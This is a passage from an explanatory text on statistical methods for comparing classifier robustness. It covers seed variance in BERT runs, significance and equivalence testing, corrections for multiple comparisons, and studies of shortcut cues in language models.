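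They also found that tests this weak were common. On a standard set of 1,821 film-review sentences, a new classifier had to beat the best existing one by about 1 point for the test to have adequate power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.57 points.

For other measures, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The tester generates thousands of datasets that contain the assumed difference, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant. The simulation has to be done before the real test. Power calculated afterwards from the observed difference adds nothing to the p-value, and a tester who keeps adding pairs until the result is significant will eventually make any two classifiers appear to differ.

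A language model used as a classifier may answer the same text differently each time, which adds another source of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question can therefore increase statistical power considerably. In an example by Miller, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and may increase the variation between questions.

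### How much training runs differ

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. They varied only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out pairs.

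The team then used HANS, a set of test pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one. It fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". These are results for some of the types of pair on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| Type of pair | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
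|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

When scores have a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, the gap between two randomly chosen runs has a standard deviation of about 24. Someone who trained BERT once and another model once could easily find a 20-point gap on swapped sentences even if the two methods were equally good. McNemar's test would not help, because it would correctly show a difference between the best and worst of the 100 runs even though the same method produced both.

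But runs don't always vary on difficult examples. All 100 classifiers failed almost completely on the passive sentences, so one run would have been enough to show the failure.

According to McCoy and colleagues, a parallel study by Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of variability more broadly but in less detail, for three models on 12 datasets with ten runs each. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divides the 100 BERT classifiers into two groups, one that uses grammar and one that mostly ignores word order. With such groups, a sample of five runs can be misleading. If a fifth of all runs belong to the better group, there is a 33% chance that all five come from the other group.

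Larger models may also vary more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a small dataset of possible paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test-set error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Some of this variation arises because each run happens to suit some test examples better than others, and that part would disappear on an unlimited test set. Without it, the standard deviation was an estimated 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. The BERT-base runs were therefore almost equally good, and choosing the best ones on separate data gained only 0.09 points. The BERT-large runs did differ in quality. Kamp and colleagues also used BERT-large, though for a different task.

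### The uncertainty of Kamp and colleagues' results

Five runs per classifier are enough for a rough test of whether the gaps exceed the variation between runs. For two methods with five runs each, gap g and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

t = g / √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5).

With so few runs, t has to exceed about 2.4 or 2.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The table compares the CRF version with the sentence-trained classifier on the three after-sets:

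| Test | Gap in accuracy | t | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4.8 points | 1.8 | 0.12 | −1.7 to 11.3 |
| T2 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 0.01 | 4.2 to 19.8 |
| T3 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 0.001 | 5.3 to 13.9 |

On T2 and T3, the CRF version's lead is larger than variation between training runs would easily explain. On T1 it isn't, mainly because the sentence-trained runs varied so much.

This calculation treats the sentences as fixed, so it predicts how newly trained classifiers would do on the same sentences, not on new ones. For two single classifiers with the T3 accuracies and unrelated errors, the choice of 200 sentences alone would give an interval of about plus or minus 9 points. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller, because the classifiers are likely to get many of the same sentences wrong and each score is an average over five runs. A tester with the individual answers could include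 both sources of uncertainty by running a bootstrap that resamples runs as well as pairs. With five runs, this would still somewhat understate the variation between runs.

The *drops* are harder to assess, because Kamp and colleagues report how much the accuracies varied between runs but not how much the drops did. If runs that do well before the edit also do well after it, the drops vary little. If they do badly after it, the drops vary a lot. The published figures still set limits on the standard error:

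| Test | CRF version's drop minus sentence-trained drop | Smallest possible standard error | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −0.5 points | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| T2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| T3 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

The CRF version has smaller drops on T1 and T3, but even in the best case its advantage is within about one standard error of zero. The sentence-trained classifier's advantage on T2 could be clear or indistinguishable from chance, depending on the missing figures. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the CRF version is more accurate on two of the edited sets, but no good evidence that the edits reduce its accuracy less.

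### Testing many things at once

At the 5% level, a test of two equally robust classifiers gives a false alarm one time in twenty. A tester who compares them on 50 groups will get 2.5 false alarms on average, and if the groups are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. If the groups overlap, false alarms tend to occur together, but the average stays the same.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 groups and a threshold of 0.05, a p-value has to be below 0.001. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

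Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which reduces power. With a threshold of 0.001, detecting a 5-point difference in drops takes about 2,050 pairs per group instead of 940. A tester who only wants groups to investigate further can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false alarms. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/50, and accepts the first k results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, covers paired and clustered comparisons and refers to corrections of this kind.

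The tester has to decide in advance which tests to count. Kamp and colleagues compared two token-trained classifiers with the sentence-trained one on six sets, which makes twelve comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.004. Of the three results above, only the one on T3 is significant at that threshold. Counting only the three after-sets raises the threshold to 0.017, and the result on T2 is then significant too.

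### When no difference appears

A non-significant result doesn't show that two classifiers are equally robust. A test with 20 pairs will rarely detect a difference, even if one exists. If the observed difference in drops is 1 point and the interval is plus or minus 7.6 points, the true difference could be as large as about 9 points in the same direction or about 7 in the opposite one.

To show that two classifiers are about equally robust, the tester needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest difference in drops that would not matter in practice. If a tenth of all incoming messages contain typos, for example, a 3-point difference in drops changes overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, which may be acceptable. The tester then calculates a 90% interval for the difference in drops. If the whole interval lies between −3 and 3, the classifiers are equivalent within that margin.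 (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.)

With 200 pairs and the variance assumed above, the 90% interval is plus or minus 6.4 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 3 points. The tester needs about 2,900 pairs for an 80% chance of establishing it when the true difference is zero. The tester also has to fix the margin before seeing the interval, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, because otherwise they could choose a margin that fits the interval.

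The same study includes a check in which both samples come from the same model, so any difference must be due to chance. A tester comparing training methods could do this by splitting ten runs of one method into two groups of five and analysing them as if they came from different methods. If the tester tries many splits and well over 5% of them show a "significant" difference, the error bars are too small.

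## What a measured difference shows about the classifiers

Suppose classifiers A and B sort customers' emails into complaints and other messages. A tester adds spelling mistakes to 200 emails, and B loses more accuracy than A, by more than chance would explain. The tester might conclude anything from "A lost less accuracy on these 200 emails" to "A is more robust", but the second needs far more evidence than the first.

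### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A copes better than B with these 200 emails | Correct gold labels, and the same emails for both classifiers |
| A copes better with added spelling mistakes of this kind | Enough emails from enough sources to rule out chance, examples with both gold labels, and a control edit |
| A copes better with emails that customers misspell | Emails with real mistakes, or evidence that the added mistakes resemble them |
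| A is more robust than B | Many kinds of edit and several independent datasets, with A at least level on nearly all |

Each claim also needs the evidence listed in the rows above it. A claim about training methods, in any row, also needs several training runs.

Results on added spelling mistakes may not hold for real ones, because a program that swaps random letters makes different mistakes from a customer who spells by ear. Customers who misspell may also write shorter or angrier emails. One solution is to collect emails with real mistakes and have someone correct them. Using the corrected emails as the before-set and the originals as the after-set ensures that the two sets differ only in spelling.

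No finite set of tests can establish the last claim, and one well-supported exception, such as NB's lead over CH on opposites, is enough to refute it. Listing the edits and datasets on which A was ahead is usually safer.

### What a pass leaves open

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a classifier is wrong somewhere near a test example, but a pass can't confirm that it is right everywhere nearby, because nobody can label every sentence near that example. The same is true of ordinary test sets, adversarial examples and other perturbations.

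In the example of telling stars from moons, suppose classifier A relies on the number of white pixels and classifier B on location. If the tester moves the shapes to new corners, A passes and B fails. This shows that B has a fault and that A is the better choice for pictures with moved shapes. But A doesn't recognize shapes either, and it would fail a test with larger moons.

A classifier can also pass on a sentence and fail on a very similar one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, looked for such cases in the sentiment of film-review sentences. Some of their classifiers had special training to resist synonym swaps, and established attacks on the test sentences succeeded only 23.0% to 71.6% of the time. The team's own search had two steps:

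1. A language model replaces a few words in a test sentence with others that sound natural. The new sentence may have a different meaning.
2. A program swaps one word in the new sentence for a listed synonym and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

For about 96% of the test sentences, the search found a neighbouring sentence on which a synonym swap changed the classifier's answer. These neighbours differed from the original sentences by only 1.3 words on average. One test sentence compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease". The search replaced "grease" with "musicals", and swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" then changed the classifier's prediction from 60% negative to 67% positive.

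This example also shows a weakness of the study, since "unhealthy" is hardly a synonym for "bad" here. Because the program searched for failures, the 96% doesn't measure how common failures are among neighbouring sentences. To compare A and B, a tester could draw neighbours at random, apply the same swap to each, and count how often each classifier changes its answer.

### Why a classifier fails

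Before blaming a failure on the classifier, the tester has to rule out wrong labels, clumsy edits and label bias. The remaining explanations are that the training data never contained anything like the edited text, or that the classifier's design prevents it from learning to handle such text. The difference matters because a developer can often fix the first problem by adding a few training examples.

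Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. The tester continues training the classifier on a small number of edited examples, then scores it on other edited examples and on the ordinary test set. There are three main outcomes:

- **The gap closes**, and ordinary accuracy stays high. The original training data probably lacked variety.
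- **Neither score changes.** The classifier can't adapt even after seeing examples, which points to a weakness in its design.
- **Ordinary accuracy falls**, whatever happens on the edited examples. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because their labels occur in different proportions.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five of Naik and colleagues' tests with two language-inference systems of the time, ESIM and a decomposable attention model:

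| Test | Result for both systems |
|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap closes |
| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap closes |
| Spelling mistakes | Little change |
| First sentence made much longer | Little change |
| Reasoning about numbers | Gap closes, but ordinary accuracy falls |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training data, to close over 90% of the gap on the first two tests. NB had dropped 34.7 points on the negation test, so a large drop can have a cause that is easy to fix. Further training hardly helped with spelling mistakes, even for a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter.

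Closing the gap on a test doesn't prove that a classifier has learned a new skill. ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical test with 100 examples, but it can't have learned arithmetic from so few. In 35% of the test's examples, the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these have the label "neutral". Three simple rules of this kind score over 80%. The same doubt applies to the tests with added phrases, because a system could close the gap just by learning to ignore "and false is not true".

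The tester should train A and B on the same additional examples. If B's disadvantage disappears, the original result mostly reflected B's training data. This method doesn't work if nearly all the examples have the same label, as in T2 and T3, because a classifier can learn to always give that label.

### Whether training on some tests helps with others

Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of edit, so their study doesn't show whether a classifier learns anything broader. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, tested this with HateCheck's 29 functions, which belong to 11 classes such as negation, threats and spelling variations. They trained BERT first on one of the two tweet collections behind B-D and B-F, then on part of HateCheck. In each experiment, they left one function, one class or one identity group out of training.

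| Test material | Effect of training on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| Functions left out of training | Higher accuracy (p < 0.001) |
| Identity groups left out of training | Higher accuracy (p < 0.001) |
| Whole classes left out of training | No significant change (p = 0.72 and 0.17) |
| Ordinary tweets | Lower F1 (p between < 0.001 and 0.02) |

The improvement was larger for identity groups than for functions. This is expected, since the groups share many of HateCheck's templates. A classifier can also learn about harmless sentences with negation from hateful ones, but not when the whole negation class is missing from its training data.

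The lower scores on tweets came partly from shortcuts in HateCheck. All its cases with unusual spelling, including those with spaces between letters, are hateful. After training on these cases, one classifier confidently labelled a harmless tweet hateful because its author had put spaces between the letters in a request for a scholarship.

A developer who trains B on a test suite can therefore raise B's score there while making B worse at the task it was built for. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) found the same problem, but also found that training on ordinary examples and test cases together reduced the damage. A tester comparing A and B should ask whether either was trained on the suite or on something very similar. Good results on one kind of negation may help predict results on other kinds, but they are little help in predicting results on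 reclaimed slurs.

### When a stable score is a bad sign

A smaller drop should count in a classifier's favour only if the edited text still contains enough information to answer. Consider the sentences "The ship carried only grain" and "There was no grain on the ship", which contradict each other. Without the nouns, they become "The carried only" and "There was no on the". A person can no longer tell whether they contradict each other, but a classifier that associates "no" with contradiction will still give the expected answer.

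Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed words in this way from several standard datasets. They tested eight large language models, most of them without any examples of the task, and smaller models such as RoBERTa that had been trained for it. They mainly compare two collections of sentence pairs, MNLI and ANLI. MNLI is a large collection written by crowd workers, with many accidental cues in the second sentence of the pairs. ANLI's writers tried to fool strong models, which left less room for such cues.

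The table shows R, the share of above-chance accuracy kept, for each system without nouns.

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |

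Every system that answered directly kept much more on MNLI than on ANLI, though the ANLI figure for RoBERTa comes from a larger version trained on more data. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, but one model tested on 400 items per task doesn't show that reasoning models in general behave differently. The two sizes of OLMo 3 hardly differed on MNLI.

**Label bias**, a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the input, can distort these figures. With nouns removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single answer to 87% of them, up from 52%. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias by averaging each answer's score over all items with the same edit and subtracting that average before choosing the highest-scoring answer. After the correction, the model kept 49% of its above-chance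 performance.

The correction can affect which model looks more stable. By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps less than Mistral Large 3 (22% against 36%). With the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro might keep more than Mistral Large 3, but Mistral's service doesn't return the scores needed to check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corrected figure, 49%, describes how much the model can still work out from the remaining words. The raw figure describes the answers a user would get, so it also matters when choosing a classifier for practical use.

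#### Cues or memory

A model might do well on MNLI with the nouns removed because it has memorized the original sentences. To check, the team searched the public training data of the OLMo models for the items' first sentences. If memorization explained the results, accuracy should fall less on items whose first sentence was found than on the others. Only seven of the 80 comparisons across four models showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

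The evidence for cues is stronger. The team trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right on 54.3% of MNLI items, so many items contain a usable cue. Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on these items than on the rest. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "no", lowered its accuracy more on these items than on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same reversal, but the other models showed no consistent pattern on MNLI.

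The team then made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote the second sentences for most of the items, either in MNLI's style (168 items) or with instructions to avoid the usual cues (148). The other 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the team kept only the items whose labels matched the intended answer.

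| Words left in the new items | Kept on MNLI-style items | Kept on items without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. The gap ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 25 for Qwen3.8-27B. With so few items, a 4-point gap means little on its own, and the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same items. Coincidence is much less likely, though, because the second row shows a reversal in all seven models tested that way. Still, most items had only one annotator, and the sentences without cues were longer, so cues may not explain the whole difference.

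Background knowledge is a third possible reason for a stable score. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when given no evidence. A classifier that used only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models' performance without evidence probably came from background knowledge.

A tester who removes words should first check whether people can still answer. If they can't, the classifier with the smaller drop may rely more on cues, though that doesn't mean it lacks the intended skill. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the unedited items without cues, so they could evidently do the task without them.

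### Learning arguments or learning datasets

The claim that token-trained classifiers learn arguments better raises the same problem. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested four models on 17 English datasets for finding sentences with arguments. Three were standard models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). The fourth, WRAP, had additional training to recognize the parts of an argument across topics. They trained each model on at most 1,700 sentences per dataset, split equally between the two labels, and tested every combination of training and test dataset.

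The best model scored an average F1 of 0.79 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Of the scores on unfamiliar datasets, 97% were below that average and 62% were below 0.65. AEC, whose labels depend on five markers such as "so" and "if", is an extreme case. Models trained on AEC reached 0.96 on that dataset but no more than 0.63 on any other.

Then the team removed function words, connecting words and punctuation, about half of every sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". What remains is mostly the topic, with few signs that anyone is arguing for anything. These are the average F1 scores over all 289 combinations of datasets, and over tests in which the models trained on 16 datasets and faced the seventeenth:

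| Model | All combinations: before → after | Trained on 16 datasets: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.65 → 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

Removing the words that connect a claim to its reasons didn't change RoBERTa's score in the first column. Feger and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa probably wasn't using those words, rather than that it is the most robust model. They see WRAP's larger drop as a sign that it had learned more about arguments, which fits its better scores on unfamiliar datasets.

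That interpretation is reasonable, but the advantage is small. One of the 17 datasets, TACO, consists of tweets and shares two authors with WRAP, which was originally designed for Twitter. Without TACO, WRAP's lead over RoBERTa after training on 16 datasets shrinks from about 0.013 to 0.007. Shortcuts also don't fully explain the low scores on unfamiliar datasets. The datasets define arguments differently, so a model can follow one definition correctly and be marked wrong under another.

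None of the four models was token-trained in Kamp and colleagues' sense, so the study doesn't contradict their conclusion, but it does show that the conclusion needs evidence from beyond AURC-8. A classifier that has learned AURC-8's annotation rules especially well will score higher on new topics from AURC-8 without necessarily being better at recognizing arguments. A direct test would train both kinds of classifier on AURC-8 and score them on these other datasets. A token-trained classifier's answers can be converted to sentence labels, so the datasets would not need word-level labels.

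### Do the tests predict performance on other data?

A perturbation test is most useful if its results also hold for unedited text, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected 101 combinations of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022, and trained 19 models on them. In 14 combinations, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary held-out examples and lost no more than three points on data from another source, so tests of this kind had become too easy to reveal much.

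Models still did poorly on some purpose-built tests. All 19 models scored over 89% on the Quora question pairs, but their accuracy on CheckList tests for that task was as low as 51%. On seven of the 53 tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models usually did better, though on some tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next. In language inference, accuracy held up under some changes of data source, but models failed on parts of HANS and on ANLI, where the best score on the third round was 49.6%.

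These models are old, but it still matters that a classifier can handle text from a new source well and fail a purpose-built test, so neither result can replace the other. Gupta and colleagues warn that challenge sets may not reflect ordinary shifts such as a change of genre. The HateCheck experiments support this, because training raised scores on the suite but lowered them on tweets.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 versions that differed in wording, number of worked examples, random noise and temperature. They measured robustness as the share of questions to which a model gave the same answer in all 24 versions. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and they suggest that models will become robust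 largely without separate effort as they master a task.

More accurate models may be more consistent across tasks, but this relationship is much less useful for comparing two classifiers on one task. The six datasets range from film reviews, where the models averaged 97% accuracy, to graduate-level science questions, where they averaged 45%. Most of the relationship can come from these differences in difficulty. Within a dataset, models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. On a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on only 56%.

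A model can also be consistent because it reliably fails. The paper includes results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that has its own robustness score. On one of its datasets, the smallest Llama 3.1 model had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, but the highest robustness score, at 63%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also conclude that different types of perturbation are "largely equivalent", like different sources of random noise. If so, a tester could pick any edit and expect the same ranking. FLUKE's results contradict this, and Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that an edit can be critical for one task and irrelevant for another.

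The 24 versions made minor changes to the prompt that should never affect the answer, whereas FLUKE changed the text to be classified and sometimes its correct label. Even for prompts, the evidence that edits are equivalent is weaker than it seems. The effect sizes were at most about 0.005, so the type of change explained no more than about 0.5% of the variation in whether individual answers were right. At 73% accuracy, a gap of about six points between two equally large groups would produce an effect of that size. Many comparisons of classifiers involve smaller gaps, so testers should not assume that one edit can substitute for another.

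### Kamp and colleagues' conclusion, claim by claim

Kamp and colleagues conclude that token-trained classifiers are "generally more robust". How well this conclusion is supported depends on which of the four claims they mean.

**On these items**, it holds for accuracy but not consistently for drops.

For T2 and T3, the evidence that the CRF version is more accurate after the edit is fairly good, but it covers only arguments on two topics. The evidence that the CRF version's accuracy drops less is weak.

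Kamp and colleagues argue that the situations they tested are more likely to occur in natural text than missing sentence boundaries are. This is plausible because phrases like "he thinks that" are common, but Kamp and colleagues did not measure how common. On unedited sentences, T4 to T6 showed no clear difference. The token-trained classifiers did better on new topics, but perhaps only because the sentence-trained classifier was reproduced poorly.

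The measured difference does not directly support the claim that one classifier is more robust than the other in general, because all the sentences came from one dataset and the tests used only three kinds of edit.
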